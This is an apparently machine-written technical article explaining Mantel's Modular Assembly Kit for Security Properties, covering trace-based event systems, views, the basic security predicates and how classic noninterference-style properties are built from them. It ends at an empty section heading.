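# Assembling information-flow security properties from basic security predicates

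## Systems as sets of traces, and why security has many definitions

The Modular Assembly Kit for Security Properties (MAKS) is a mathematical framework from the field of information-flow security for stating and proving that a computer system keeps certain activity secret. Heiko Mantel, a computer scientist then at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence in Saarbrücken, developed it between 2000 and 2003. Access control keeps people from opening files without permission, whereas information-flow control, as Grewe, Mantel and colleagues (2018) describe it in *I-MAKS*, aims to prevent leaks after a legitimate access. For example, a program with permission to read a secret file may still let an outsider work out the contents from its public messages.

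Researchers have defined the absence of such leaks in many ways, and the definitions disagree. MAKS splits them into small conditions, which Mantel calls basic security predicates, and rebuilds each definition by combining these conditions. Most of the definitions derive from a single one, which works well for deterministic systems but not for nondeterministic ones.

### Noninterference and where it breaks

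Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, modelled a system as a state machine. Users issue commands, each command takes the machine from one state to the next, and an output function gives what each user sees in each state. The machine is deterministic, so a given sequence of commands always leads to the same state and the same screens. Suppose a group G of users handles secrets and a group G′ does not. Let w be any sequence of commands, each labelled with the user who issued it. Let purge(w) be what remains of w after deleting every command from a member of G, and let out(w, u) be what user u sees after w. Then G does not interfere with G′ if, for every w and every user u in G′,

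out(w, u) = out(purge(w), u).

Removing everything the secret users did leaves the public users' screens unchanged. Goguen and Meseguer also state the condition for a set of commands instead of a group of users, and illustrate it with a file. If the commands that create, write, modify or delete the file do not interfere with a particular user, and the file did not exist at the start, then that user will always get the answer that it does not exist, whatever anyone has done to it since.

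The equation only makes sense if out(w, u) is a single value. Consider a machine with two users, Alice, who handles secrets, and Bob, who does not. Alice can press a save button once. At some point the machine shows Bob a bit, 0 or 1. The specification allows either value, and Alice's button has no influence on which one Bob sees, so nothing leaks. But Bob may see a 1 in a run with Alice's command and a 0 in a run without it. Requiring equal outputs would therefore classify the machine as insecure. This would happen even if Alice did not exist, because two runs without any command can differ in the same way.

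Grewe and colleagues call noninterference too restrictive for nondeterministic specifications, and McLean (1994) notes in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* that it does not directly apply to nondeterministic systems. Banning nondeterminism is not very practical, because specifications written early in a project deliberately leave choices for engineers to settle later.

The replacement considers what Bob can infer from what he sees. Suppose he has seen a 1. If some of the runs that could have produced it contain Alice's command and others do not, he cannot tell whether she pressed the button. Mantel, in *Unwinding Possibilistic Security Properties*, assumes the worst case, an observer who knows the whole system and can construct every behaviour that fits what he saw. The system is secure if that set of behaviours is large enough to keep him from being certain about anything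 confidential. Definitions of this kind are called *possibilistic* because they concern which runs are possible and ignore how probable each one is. They differ on how large the set must be, and there is no agreed answer.

### Events, traces and event systems

An *event* is an atomic action of a system, such as sending or receiving one message. A *trace* is a finite sequence of events that records one possible run, or part of a run. The events for the machine above are save, show0 and show1. In the trace ⟨save, show1⟩, Alice presses her button and Bob then sees a 1. The empty trace is ⟨⟩.

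A set of traces is *prefix-closed* if it contains every initial piece of every trace in it. A system that can produce ⟨save, show1⟩ can also produce ⟨⟩ and ⟨save⟩, because it must produce them first. The *projection* of a trace τ to a set of events X, written τ|X, is τ with all events outside X deleted and the order unchanged. Bob sees only the events show0 and show1, so the projection of ⟨save, show1⟩ to Bob's events is ⟨show1⟩.

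An *event system* consists of a set of events E, disjoint subsets I and O of E for the inputs and outputs, and a prefix-closed set Tr of possible traces over E. The environment controls the inputs, and the system controls the outputs and the internal events (those in neither I nor O). In the example, save is the only input, and show0 and show1 are the outputs. If Alice saves at most once and Bob sees at most one bit, Tr has eight members: ⟨⟩, ⟨save⟩, ⟨show0⟩, ⟨show1⟩, and the four traces that combine save with one of the bits in either order. The nondeterminism lies in the choice of the next event; for example, either bit may follow ⟨save⟩.

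This machine refuses a second save. Much earlier work assumed that a system can never refuse an input, because a refusal gives information to whoever sent the input. Mantel (2002) considers that assumption quite restrictive and drops it in *On the Composition of Secure Systems*.

Large systems consist of smaller ones, so the model also includes a way to connect them. Two event systems are composable if every event they share is an output of one and an input of the other. Their *parallel composition* has all the events of both, and its possible traces are exactly those whose projection to each component's events is a possible trace of that component. The components therefore perform shared events together. For example, if one component can do *in* and then *pass*, and another can do *pass* and then *out*, the composed system can produce only ⟨in, pass, out⟩ and its prefixes. It cannot produce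 ⟨in, out⟩, because the projection to the second component is ⟨out⟩, and that component never does *out* before *pass*. Shared events become internal to the composed system, so its only input is *in* and its only output is *out*.

### How much uncertainty is enough

The events Bob can see are low-level (L), and all others are high-level (H). If Bob observes the sequence ν, he can infer only that the actual trace is one of the possible traces τ with τ|L = ν. In the original machine, Bob can't rule out anything Alice might have done when he observes ⟨show1⟩, because the three traces consistent with it are ⟨show1⟩, ⟨save, show1⟩ and ⟨show1, save⟩.

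If we change the machine so that it can show a 1 only after a save, the only explanation left is ⟨save, show1⟩. Bob then knows that Alice saved, which is clearly a leak.

Suppose instead that a save forces the bit to be 0. If Bob sees a 1, the only possible traces are ⟨show1⟩ and ⟨show1, save⟩, so he knows that Alice did not save before the bit appeared. He can never be sure that she did save. Whether this machine is secure depends on whether the absence of a save must also be secret. The machine satisfies one well-known property, *noninference*, which requires that τ|L be a possible trace for every possible trace τ. This means that every observation could have come about with no high-level activity. Another well-known property, *separability*, requires that any high-level sequence the system can produce be compatible with any low-level sequence it can produce, in every possible interleaving.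 The machine violates separability because ⟨save, show1⟩ is not a possible trace.

Separability implies noninference, but Mantel (2005) points out in *The Framework of Selective Interleaving Functions and the Modular Assembly Kit* that it also rules out all flows from the low level to the high level, which are usually harmless. A system in which Alice can read Bob's public messages and react to them would not satisfy separability. Which definition is best depends on the application, and Mantel (2001), in *Preserving Information Flow Properties under Refinement*, does not expect a general answer.

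### Views

Part of the disagreement goes away once the specification distinguishes between events that Bob cannot see and events that he must not find out about. Consider a server that writes an audit record for the administrator whenever Bob sends a request, and replies to Bob only afterwards. Its longest trace is ⟨request, audit, reply⟩. The audit record is a high-level event, and noninference fails because ⟨request, reply⟩ is not a possible trace. Bob can deduce that the server wrote a record, but the record reflects only his own request, so no secret has leaked. McLean objects more generally that noninference is too strong for any system that can produce high-level output without high-level input.

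MAKS handles this with a *view*, which divides all events into three disjoint sets (V, N, C) for one observer. V contains the events the observer can see. C contains the confidential events, which the observer cannot see and must not be able to infer anything about. N contains the *don't-care* events, which the observer cannot see but whose occurrence need not stay secret.

Two views of the low-level observer recur throughout Mantel's work:

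- (L, ∅, H): the low-level events are visible, and every high-level event is confidential.
- (L, H \ HI, HI), where HI is the set of high-level inputs: only those inputs are confidential, and the other high-level events are don't-care events.

The audit server leaks under the view that makes all of H confidential, but not under the view that protects only high-level inputs, because it then has no confidential events. Someone has to choose between these views by deciding what the secret is, since the choice is not a mathematical one. Putting an event in N still leaves the secrets in C protected. For example, if the server wrote an audit record only after some confidential command, then Bob could deduce the command whenever he could deduce the record, and the system would fail because it leaked the command.

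### A condition on the whole set of traces

In the standard theory of program correctness, which goes back to Alpern and Schneider, a property is a set of traces. A system satisfies the property if all its traces belong to that set, so each trace can be checked on its own. Every such property is the intersection of a *safety* property (nothing bad ever happens) and a *liveness* property (something good eventually happens). The theory also includes general results about connecting components, but information-flow security does not fit into it.

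McLean showed that no set of traces can express the requirement that every low-level behaviour be compatible with every high-level behaviour. Suppose there were such a set P, so that a system is secure exactly when all its traces are in P. The system that can produce all traces meets the requirement trivially, so P would have to contain every trace. Every system would then be secure, including one that repeats each high-level input as a low-level output one step later. But that system violates the requirement, so no such P exists. The echoing system is insecure because of the traces it lacks, and each trace it does have would be harmless if the system could also produce the missing ones.

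A small example from Mantel's 2001 paper has the same structure. A system has two low-level events, l1 and l2, and one high-level event, h. Each can occur at most once, in any order, which makes 16 possible traces, and the system is secure. An engineer then restricts l2 to occur only after l1 or h. This removes the five traces that begin with l2 and adds none. An observer who sees only l2 now knows that h has occurred, because ⟨h, l2⟩ is the only remaining trace that fits. Removing traces has made the system insecure, although it can never break a safety property.

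Possibilistic security properties are therefore closure properties of sets of traces, which require that if certain traces are possible, certain others are possible too. Any set of traces can be enlarged until it satisfies such a property. In Mantel's example, adding back ⟨l2⟩ and ⟨l2, l1⟩ is enough to restore noninference.

Other quantities, such as the average response time over all runs, also fall outside the standard theory, but for response time the average within a single long run is a decent substitute. McLean found no comparably simple substitute for confidentiality. Because confidentiality falls outside the theory, the existing methods for proving safety and liveness properties, and for carrying them over from components to a whole system, do not apply to it, and security researchers had to build their own.

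### The assembly kit

Researchers proposed many definitions of security. Sutherland proposed nondeducibility in 1986, McCullough proposed generalized noninterference and restrictiveness in 1987, and forward correctability, noninference, separability and the perfect security property followed within about a decade. The differences between the definitions were often subtle. Proofs about connecting components used quite different techniques for different properties, and a result for one property was of little help with another. McLean's 1994 framework treated whole classes of properties at once, but it could not express all of these properties. In 2005, Mantel wrote that his main motivation had been to overcome this limitation while keeping the ability to reason about entire classes.

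In July 2000, *Possibilistic definitions of security* (Mantel, 2000) introduced the basic security predicates and constructed generalized noninterference and separability from them. The paper on unwinding, a technique for proving security by checking single transitions, followed in October. The next year, *Information flow control and applications* (Mantel, 2001) addressed features that real distributed systems need and existing models could not handle, such as information filters and explicit downgrading of secrets. The study of refinement that contains the 16-trace example also appeared in 2001. The 2002 paper on composition derived old and new results about connected components from a single lemma.

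Mantel's 2003 doctoral thesis at Saarland University, *A uniform framework for the formal specification and verification of information flow*, brought this work together and identified two ideas behind the framework. The first is to separate what is specific to an application, such as the choice of confidential events, from what is not, and the second is to assemble the application-independent part from primitive building blocks.

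The proofs existed only on paper until 2018, when Grewe and colleagues formalized the 2003 version in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that checks every step mechanically, and re-verified the unwinding and composition results. They found one incorrect step, in the proof of the lemma behind the composition results. The lemma was true, and they repaired its proof.

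## The basic security predicates

The 2003 version of MAKS, which Grewe and colleagues formalized, contains 14 basic security predicates. Each is a condition on a system's set of possible traces, relative to a view (V, N, C), and they all follow one pattern. A *perturbation* changes the confidential events of a possible trace τ in a prescribed way, for example by deleting the last one. The system may be unable to produce the resulting sequence. A *correction* then adds or removes don't-care events, leaving everything else unchanged, to produce a possible trace τ′. The system satisfies the predicate if a correction exists for every such perturbation of every possible trace.

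Neither step changes the visible events, so τ and τ′ look the same to the observer. When he observes the visible events of τ, he can't rule out τ′, whose confidential events are different.

For example, a server might respond to a confidential command by writing an internal log entry and then sending a visible reply. Without a command, it sends only the reply. Its possible traces are ⟨command, log, reply⟩, ⟨reply⟩ and their prefixes. Deleting the command from the longest trace gives ⟨log, reply⟩, which the server can't produce because it never logs without a command. But the log entry is a don't-care event, so the correction may remove it too, leaving ⟨reply⟩, which is possible. Someone who sees only the reply therefore can't tell whether there was a command. If the observer could also see the log entry, it would belong to V and the correction could not remove it. The predicate would then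 correctly fail, because the entry would reveal the command.

### Two kinds of inference

Predicates that delete events guard against an observer working out that a secret event happened, and predicates that insert events guard against an observer working out that it did not. *Possibilistic Information Flow Control for Workflow Management Systems* (2014) uses one predicate of each kind and describes them as conditions on deducing the occurrence and the non-occurrence of confidential events.

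Mantel calls these the two dimensions of possibilistic security and explains them in terms of what the observer could see next. If a secret event makes a new observation possible, anyone who makes that observation knows that the event occurred. An observer can also tell that the event has not occurred by seeing something it would have made impossible.

A little notation makes this exact. A dot joins sequences, so β.c.α starts with the sequence β, continues with the single event c and ends with the sequence α. Let Obs(β) be the set of everything the observer might see after β, as long as no further confidential event occurs:

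Obs(β) = { α|V : β.α ∈ Tr and α|C = ⟨⟩ }.

The secret event c enables nothing new after β if Obs(β.c) ⊆ Obs(β), and it disables nothing if Obs(β) ⊆ Obs(β.c). If both hold, c makes no difference to what the observer might see. Mantel connects these inclusions with refinement, where one system refines another if every trace of the first is also a trace of the second. In the first dimension, the system that has just performed c must refine the system that has not, ignoring confidential and don't-care events. The second dimension requires the reverse refinement.

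### Deletion: R and BSD

The simplest predicate is *removal* (R), which perturbs a trace by taking out all of its confidential events at once:

R: for every τ ∈ Tr there is a τ′ ∈ Tr with τ′|C = ⟨⟩ and τ′|V = τ|V.

In words, every observation could have come from a run without any confidential events. The correction may add or remove don't-care events anywhere in the trace.

*Backwards-strict deletion* (BSD) takes out one confidential event at a time:

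BSD holds if, for all sequences α and β and every c ∈ C such that β.c.α ∈ Tr and α|C = ⟨⟩, there is an α′ with β.α′ ∈ Tr, α′|V = α|V and α′|C = ⟨⟩.

The condition α|C = ⟨⟩ means that c is the last confidential event in the trace. "Backwards-strict" means that β, the part before the deleted event, must stay the same, while the part after it may change. The predicate is the inclusion Obs(β.c) ⊆ Obs(β) written out in full.

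BSD only covers deleting the last confidential event in a trace, but applying it repeatedly deletes them all. The corrected trace β.α′ is possible and has one confidential event fewer, and any that remain are in β. Applying BSD again deletes the last of these, and so on until none are left. BSD therefore implies R.

R does not imply BSD. Let h be a secret event and l a visible one, and let the possible traces be ⟨⟩, ⟨l⟩, ⟨h⟩, ⟨h, h⟩ and ⟨h, h, l⟩. R holds because an observer who sees l can explain it by ⟨l⟩. BSD fails because deleting the second h from ⟨h, h, l⟩ leaves ⟨h, l⟩, which is not possible. An observer who sees l therefore knows that h occurred either twice or not at all before it. R allows this, and whether it counts as a leak depends on what the secret is.

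### Insertion: BSI

*Backwards-strict insertion* (BSI) adds a confidential event to a trace, at any point after the last one already there:

Tr satisfies BSI if, for all sequences α and β and every c ∈ C, whenever β.α ∈ Tr and α|C = ⟨⟩, there is an α′ with β.c.α′ ∈ Tr, α′|V = α|V and α′|C = ⟨⟩.

After any possible trace β, whatever the observer sees, a confidential event c could have occurred right after β without his noticing. That is, Obs(β) ⊆ Obs(β.c) for every such β and c.

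BSI also requires the system to be *total* in C, meaning that it can never refuse a confidential event. This follows from the case where α is empty, since β.c must then be a possible trace for every possible trace β and every confidential event c. The requirement has little to do with secrecy and holds even if V is empty, when the observer sees no events.

BSD allows the confidential events in any possible trace to be deleted, from last to first. BSI then allows new ones to be inserted, from first to last, anywhere among the visible events. Together, they make every observation compatible with every sequence of confidential events, at every timing relative to the visible events.

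### Two systems that fail in opposite ways

Two small systems show why a definition of security may need both kinds of predicate. Each has one secret event h and one visible event l, so V = {l}, C = {h} and N is empty. Without don't-care events, corrections can't change anything, so the perturbed sequence itself must be possible.

In system A, l can occur only if some h has occurred earlier. There are no other restrictions, so the possible traces are ⟨⟩ and every sequence that starts with h.

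- R fails. The observer sees one l in ⟨h, l⟩, and the only sequence that shows him the same thing without any h is ⟨l⟩, which system A can't produce.
- BSD fails on the same trace, with β empty, c = h and α = ⟨l⟩. Many other deletions work. For example, deleting the second h from ⟨h, l, h, l⟩ leaves ⟨h, l, l⟩, which is possible because the first h is still there. But a single failure is enough.
- BSI holds. Take any possible trace β.α with no h in α. If the trace is empty, inserting h gives ⟨h⟩, which is possible. Otherwise the trace starts with an h, and this h must lie in β. Then β.h.α also starts with h, so it is possible.

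In system A, an observer who sees l can conclude that h has occurred, but no observation can prove that h has not occurred. This is because Obs(⟨⟩) contains only the empty observation, while Obs(⟨h⟩) contains sequences of any number of l's, including none.

In system B, every possible trace consists of any number of l's followed by any number of h's, so l cannot occur after an h.

- R holds. Removing every h from a possible trace leaves a row of l's, which is possible.
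- BSD holds. Take any possible trace β.h.α with no h in α. Since l can't follow h, α must be empty. Deleting h leaves β, a prefix of a possible trace and therefore possible.
- BSI fails. Inserting h at the start of ⟨l⟩ gives ⟨h, l⟩, which system B can't produce.

System B resembles a warrant canary, a notice that a company keeps republishing until it receives a secret court order. Readers learn from each new notice that no order had arrived by then, and BSI rules out this inference. When a real canary's notices stop, readers also infer that an order has arrived. System B still satisfies BSD, because its set of traces specifies only that l may occur, not that it must. The absence of l is therefore always compatible with a run in which no order came.

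### Admissible insertions: BSIA

BSI is often too strong. Alice's machine from the previous section leaks nothing, but it violates BSI because she can save only once, which makes ⟨save, save⟩ impossible. The machine blocks the second save whatever Bob sees, so he learns nothing from the block.

*Backwards-strict insertion of admissible events* (BSIA) adds a premise to BSI, and requires an insertion only where the confidential event could plausibly have occurred. A parameter ρ determines what counts as plausible. Formally it is a function that picks a set of events for each view, such as "the confidential events of this view". An event c is ρ-*admissible* after β if it is possible after some trace that agrees with β on the events in ρ:

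Adm(ρ, β, c): there is a γ with γ.c ∈ Tr and γ|ρ = β|ρ.

BSIA requires that, for all sequences α and β and every c ∈ C, if β.α ∈ Tr, α|C = ⟨⟩ and Adm(ρ, β, c), then there is an α′ with β.c.α′ ∈ Tr, α′|V = α|V and α′|C = ⟨⟩.

Whether Alice's machine satisfies BSIA depends on ρ. If ρ is empty, any two traces agree on it, so a save is admissible after every trace as long as it is possible after some trace. BSIA then still requires a second save, which the machine cannot perform, so BSIA fails. If ρ = C, a second save is admissible only if the machine can save after some trace that already contains exactly one save. It cannot, so BSIA does not require a second save. A first save is admissible at any point, and the machine can always perform one, before or after the bit, so BSIA holds.

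The choice of ρ also determines whether secret activity may depend on public activity. Suppose Bob can post a public message and Alice can then write a secret note about it, but no note is possible before the message. The possible traces are ⟨⟩, ⟨message⟩ and ⟨message, note⟩, and information flows only from Bob to Alice. With ρ = C, a note is admissible even before the message, because the empty trace and ⟨message⟩ agree on confidential events, as neither contains any. BSIA therefore requires ⟨note, message⟩ to be possible, and fails. With ρ = V ∪ N ∪ C, γ has to equal β, so a note is admissible only where it is possible, and BSIA holds. Mantel built this second choice into his first version of BSIA in 2000, whose premise was that β.c is possible. He gave dependencies of this kind as the reason for having a premise.

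A larger ρ makes fewer events admissible and so gives a weaker predicate. Mantel showed in 2002 that, for every ρ, BSI is equivalent to BSIA together with totality in C. The equivalence separates the secrecy in BSI from the requirement that the system accept every confidential event at every moment.

System B violates BSIA as well as BSI, because an h is possible after every trace of B and is therefore admissible after every trace, whatever ρ is.

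### Where corrections may go

BSD, BSI and BSIA allow corrections only after the point of the perturbation. Other predicates are more generous or stricter. *Deletion* (D) resembles BSD but also allows corrections before that point:

The predicate D holds for Tr if, for all sequences α and β and every c ∈ C with β.c.α ∈ Tr and α|C = ⟨⟩, there are α′ and β′ such that β′.α′ ∈ Tr, β′|(V ∪ C) = β|(V ∪ C), α′|V = α|V and α′|C = ⟨⟩.

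*Insertion* (I) and *insertion of admissible events* (IA) relax BSI and BSIA in the same way.

With this extra freedom, D can hold for a system that leaks. Suppose a server may switch itself into a restricted mode, in which it replies only after a confidential override. Outside that mode, it replies freely and accepts no overrides. Its possible traces are ⟨restrict, override, reply⟩, ⟨reply⟩ and their prefixes, and the switch is a don't-care event. D holds because the correction can remove the switch along with the override, leaving ⟨reply⟩. BSD fails because the switch came before the override and has to stay, and ⟨restrict, reply⟩ is not possible. An observer who knows that the server is in restricted mode can deduce the override from the reply, and he may know the mode because the occurrence of a don't-care event need not stay secret. Grewe and colleagues warn that allowing corrections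 at arbitrary points can miss intuitively insecure behaviour. They describe backwards-strict corrections as *causal* because a change to a secret event affects only what comes after it.

*Strict* predicates allow no corrections. Strict removal (SR) requires τ|(V ∪ N) to be possible for every possible trace τ. Strict deletion (SD) requires β.α to be possible whenever β.c.α is possible and c is the last confidential event in β.c.α. *Verification of Information Flow Properties under Rational Observation* (2014) treats traces as words and a system as a language. SR then means that erasing the confidential letters from any word in the language leaves a word in the language. The logging server from the start of this section satisfies BSD but neither SD nor SR, because both require ⟨log, reply⟩, which is not possible.

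### Forward-correctable predicates

Mantel added two predicates in 2002, *forward-correctable deletion* (FCD) and *forward-correctable insertion* (FCI). They apply only to a confidential event directly before a visible one, and they control which corrections may come between the two positions. A triple Γ = (∇, Δ, Υ) of sets of events sets the limits:

- Υ contains the confidential events that the predicate may delete or insert.
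- ∇ contains the visible events before which it may do so.
- Δ contains the don't-care events that the correction may place between the perturbation and the visible event.

FCD requires that, for all sequences α and β, every c ∈ C ∩ Υ and every v ∈ V ∩ ∇, if β.c.v.α ∈ Tr and α|C = ⟨⟩, then there are α′ and δ′ with β.δ′.v.α′ ∈ Tr, where δ′ contains only events from N ∩ Δ, α′|V = α|V and α′|C = ⟨⟩.

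FCI requires that, for all sequences α and β, every c ∈ C ∩ Υ and every v ∈ V ∩ ∇, if β.v.α ∈ Tr and α|C = ⟨⟩, then there are α′ and δ′ that meet the same conditions and satisfy β.c.δ′.v.α′ ∈ Tr.

FCD differs from BSD in δ′. Suppose a server runs an internal check before it replies, but skips the check if it has received a confidential command. The possible traces are ⟨command, reply⟩, ⟨check, reply⟩ and their prefixes. BSD holds because, after the command is deleted, the correction can insert a check, which gives ⟨check, reply⟩. Now let Υ contain the command and ∇ the reply. If Δ is empty, FCD fails because it requires the reply to be possible without a check after the command is deleted. If Δ contains the check, FCD holds.

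Every system satisfies FCD and FCI if ∇ or Υ is empty, because there is then nothing to perturb. Definitions of security therefore add them to BSD and BSI. They matter when a correction in one component involves events that it shares with another.

### The naming scheme

A predicate's name encodes its perturbation and the corrections it permits. The last letters give the perturbation: R for removing all confidential events, D for deleting the last one, I for inserting one, and IA for inserting an admissible one. The letters before them give the permitted corrections: S for none, BS for corrections only after the perturbation, and FC for the forward-correctable kind. If there is no prefix, corrections are permitted anywhere.

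| Perturbation | Any correction | No correction | Later corrections only | Forward-correctable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove all confidential events | R | SR | – | – |
| Delete the last confidential event | D | SD | BSD | FCD |
| Insert a confidential event | I | SI | BSI | FCI |
| Insert an admissible confidential event | IA | SIA | BSIA | FCIA |

The two gaps are in the row for removal because removal takes out events throughout the trace, so no single point separates earlier corrections from later ones. FCIA is FCI with BSIA's admissibility premise added.

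### Which predicates imply which

Fewer permitted corrections make a stronger predicate. For deletion this gives two chains:

SD ⇒ BSD ⇒ D ⇒ R and SD ⇒ SR ⇒ R.

D implies R for the same reason that BSD does, by repeated deletion. For insertion there are two parallel chains:

SI ⇒ BSI ⇒ I and SIA ⇒ BSIA ⇒ IA.

Each predicate in the first group implies its counterpart in the second, because the admissibility premise only weakens the requirement. SD, SI and SIA imply FCD, FCI and FCIA, respectively, for every Γ. BSD, BSI and BSIA also imply them if Δ contains all the don't-care events, since δ′ is then no more restricted than any other correction.

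No deletion predicate implies an insertion predicate, or vice versa. System A satisfies SI, the strongest insertion predicate, but fails R, the weakest deletion predicate. System B satisfies SD, the strongest deletion predicate, but fails IA for every choice of ρ.

Bračevac, Gay and colleagues, in *An Isabelle/HOL Formalization of the Modular Assembly Kit for Security Properties*, prove that four of the strict predicates are equivalent to non-strict predicates under a different view. The new view, (V ∪ N, ∅, C), counts all don't-care events as visible, which leaves no events for a correction to change. SR under the old view is equivalent to R under the new one, SD to BSD, SI to BSI, and SIA to BSIA, provided that ρ picks the same set of events under both views. A strict predicate therefore protects the secrets from an observer who can see everything else.

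Moving events from visible to don't-care models an observer who sees less and so should not be able to infer more. If R, D, BSD, I, BSI or SI holds for the original view, it also holds for the new one. The same is true of IA, BSIA and SIA, but only if ρ does not shrink when the view changes.

That proviso is easy to violate. In the example of Bob's message and Alice's note, with ρ defined as V ∪ C, ρ contains both events while the message is visible, and BSIA holds. Moving the message to N hides it from the observer and leaves V empty, so ρ contains only the note. A note then counts as admissible before the message, but the machine can't perform one there. BSIA therefore fails because it implicitly requires the system to accept a confidential event, even though the observer sees nothing and no secret has leaked. A specifier can avoid this by choosing a ρ that contains C, N and V, since BSIA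 then holds for every system once V is empty.

Declaring a secret event to be a don't-care event preserves R, D and BSD. For the insertion predicates, however, Bračevac and colleagues require C to stay the same, and a small example shows why. Let c1 and c2 be confidential events that are always possible, and let the visible event v be possible only if the first event of the run was c2. BSI holds because it inserts events only after the last confidential one, so it never displaces the initial c2 in a trace that contains v. If c2 becomes a don't-care event, BSI also has to insert c1 in front of it. From ⟨c2, v⟩ this gives a trace that starts with c1, and v is no longer possible. An observer who sees v could always rule out that c1 came first, but BSI did not test for this while c2 was confidential. If the system also satisfies BSD, Mantel's 2002 theorem carries BSI over to the smaller set of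 secrets. BSD allows the events that are no longer secret to be removed first, and BSI can then insert c1 as before. This is one reason to pair predicates from both dimensions even when the specification seems to require only one.

If C is empty, all 14 predicates hold automatically. If V is empty, R, D, BSD and FCD hold automatically, because a correction can always discard whatever followed the deleted event. BSI still requires the system to be total in C. For I, totality is sufficient but not necessary, because if the system accepts a confidential event only after some don't-care event, the correction can insert that don't-care event first.

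### What makes a predicate basic

Mantel presented the framework in 2000 as open to new predicates, which others could define using a general schema. The list grew from six predicates in the 2002 paper on composition to 14 in the 2003 thesis, and people have extended it since. Grewe and colleagues mention extensions for encrypted communication and systems that never terminate.

The Isabelle formalization defines a basic security predicate loosely, as any view-dependent condition that every set of traces can be enlarged to satisfy. All 14 predicates meet this definition because the set of all sequences over E satisfies each of them. Any other condition that holds for the set of all sequences also meets it, including the requirement that a system never refuse a visible event, which protects no secret. The definition omits the pattern of perturbation and correction that gives the predicates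 their meaning.

*Characteristics of Basic Security Predicates*, a talk, set out to propose criteria for when an information-flow property counts as a basic predicate and to show that a new property meets them. According to its abstract, no such criteria exist, although the classical predicates do not always suffice in practice and have been extended in various ways. This matters in practice because the framework's methods work predicate by predicate. MAKS has a separate unwinding theorem for each of the 14 basic predicates, so a new predicate cannot be verified by unwinding until someone proves a theorem for it or derives the predicate from existing ones.

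## Known security properties as combinations of predicates

A security property in MAKS consists of a set of views and a set of basic security predicates. A system satisfies the property if every predicate holds for every view. For example, if a hosting company has two customers and neither may learn about the other's orders, the property contains one view per customer, in which the other customer's orders are confidential.

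In his 2002 paper, Mantel derives the views from a *flow policy*, which defines, for any two groups of users, whether the first group's activity is visible to the second, confidential, or neither. Usually there are only two groups. The high-level users may see everything, so their view has no confidential events. Every predicate therefore holds for it automatically, and only the low-level view needs a proof.

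### Eight definitions in one table

The library that Grewe and colleagues formalized contains eight definitions from the literature. Each uses one of the two low-level views from the first section, either (L, ∅, H), where every high-level event is confidential, or (L, H \ HI, HI), where only the high-level inputs are confidential.

| Property | View | Deletion predicates | Insertion predicates |
|---|---|---|---|
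| Noninference | (L, ∅, H) | R | – |
| Generalized noninference | (L, H \ HI, HI) | R | – |
| Generalized noninterference | (L, H \ HI, HI) | BSD | BSI |
| Interleaving-based generalized noninterference | (L, H \ HI, HI) | D | I |
| Forward correctability | (L, H \ HI, HI) | BSD, FCD | BSI, FCI |
| Nondeducibility on outputs | (L, ∅, H) | BSD | BSIA with ρ = C ∪ (V ∩ UI) |
| Separability | (L, ∅, H) | BSD | BSIA with ρ = C |
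| Perfect security property | (L, ∅, H) | BSD | BSIA with ρ = V ∪ N ∪ C |

UI is the set of inputs that come from users. In forward correctability, ∇ and Υ contain all inputs and Δ is empty.

The original definitions look very different from one another. Forward correctability, which Johnson and Thayer proposed in 1988, has four clauses, each corresponding to one predicate. Two clauses cover inserting or deleting a high-level input that no other high-level input follows (BSI and BSD). The other two cover inserting or deleting a high-level input directly before a low-level input, and allow no correction between the two inputs (FCI and FCD).

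The two versions of generalized noninterference differ in where they allow corrections. McCullough's original allows high-level outputs to change only after the altered input. McLean dropped this restriction, as did Zakinthinos and Lee in *A General Theory of Security Properties* (1997), and both papers note that the change does not affect their results. It does affect which systems count as secure. The server with a restricted mode from the previous section satisfies D but not BSD. If we change it to accept overrides at any time in either mode, this is still true, and the server also satisfies BSI and I because an additional override never prevents a reply. The changed server therefore satisfies the interleaving-based version but not McCullough's.

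### Why noninference is R

For every possible trace τ, noninference requires that τ|L is also possible, and R requires that there is a possible trace τ′ with τ′|C = ⟨⟩ and τ′|V = τ|V. Under the view (L, ∅, H), V is L and C is H.

Suppose noninference holds, and let τ be any possible trace. Let τ′ = τ|L. The trace τ′ is possible by assumption, contains no high-level events, and has the same low-level events as τ, so R holds.

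Now suppose R holds, and let τ′ be the trace it provides for τ. Since τ′|H = ⟨⟩ and N is empty, τ′ has only low-level events. Hence τ′ = τ′|L = τ|L. Since τ′ is possible, so is τ|L, and noninference holds.

The second half fails if there are don't-care events, because τ′ may contain them. Under the view (L, H \ HI, HI), R only requires some possible trace with the same low-level events and no high-level inputs, which is generalized noninference.

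Some definitions in the table also use a stronger predicate than they need. Zakinthinos and Lee's definition of the perfect security property contains noninference where the table has BSD. The two versions are equivalent because noninference and BSIA together imply BSD. Suppose ⟨h1, l1, h2, l2⟩ is possible, where h1 and h2 are high-level events and l1 and l2 are low-level. BSD requires that ⟨h1, l1, l2⟩ also be possible. Noninference implies that ⟨l1, l2⟩ is possible. Since ⟨h1⟩ is possible too, BSIA allows h1 to be reinserted to give ⟨h1, l1, l2⟩. The same argument works for any trace, by removing every high-level event and then reinserting all but the last in their original order.

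### Separability and the perfect security property

Separability, nondeducibility on outputs and the perfect security property have the same view and the same predicates. They differ only in ρ, which determines when a high-level event is admissible and therefore when BSIA requires that it can be inserted. In separability, admissibility depends only on earlier high-level events. In nondeducibility on outputs, it also depends on earlier inputs from low-level users, and in the perfect security property, it depends on all earlier events. Each property permits high-level activity to depend on the events in its ρ.

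Two small systems separate the three properties:

- Alice can write a secret note only after Bob posts a message. This violates separability, which requires ⟨note, message⟩ to be possible. It satisfies the other two properties, because the message is a user input and ρ contains it.
- A server sends Bob a reply and may then archive a copy where only Alice can see it. This violates both separability and nondeducibility on outputs, because the reply is an output and neither ρ contains it. It satisfies the perfect security property.

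Information flows only from Bob's side to Alice's in both systems, so neither leaks a secret. Zakinthinos and Lee introduced the perfect security property to accept such systems, and they argue that it is the weakest property that prevents all flow from high to low. Suppose a system violates the property's insertion condition. Then a high-level event a can occur after some trace β, and the observer could see a sequence α after β, but β.a.α is impossible. If the observer sees α after β, he learns that a did not occur in between.

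This argument treats every high-level event as a secret, which does not fit one of their own examples. They describe a system that only keeps a journal of low-level events on a high-level device, and they call it secure to show that noninference is too strong. But the perfect security property implies noninference, so any system that violates noninference also violates the perfect security property. The journal system satisfies both properties if more low-level events can occur before earlier ones are recorded. If it must write each entry before the next low-level event, it violates both, although the entries reveal only what the low-level users did. As with the audit server, the system satisfies both properties if only high-level inputs are confidential.

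### Ordering the properties by strength

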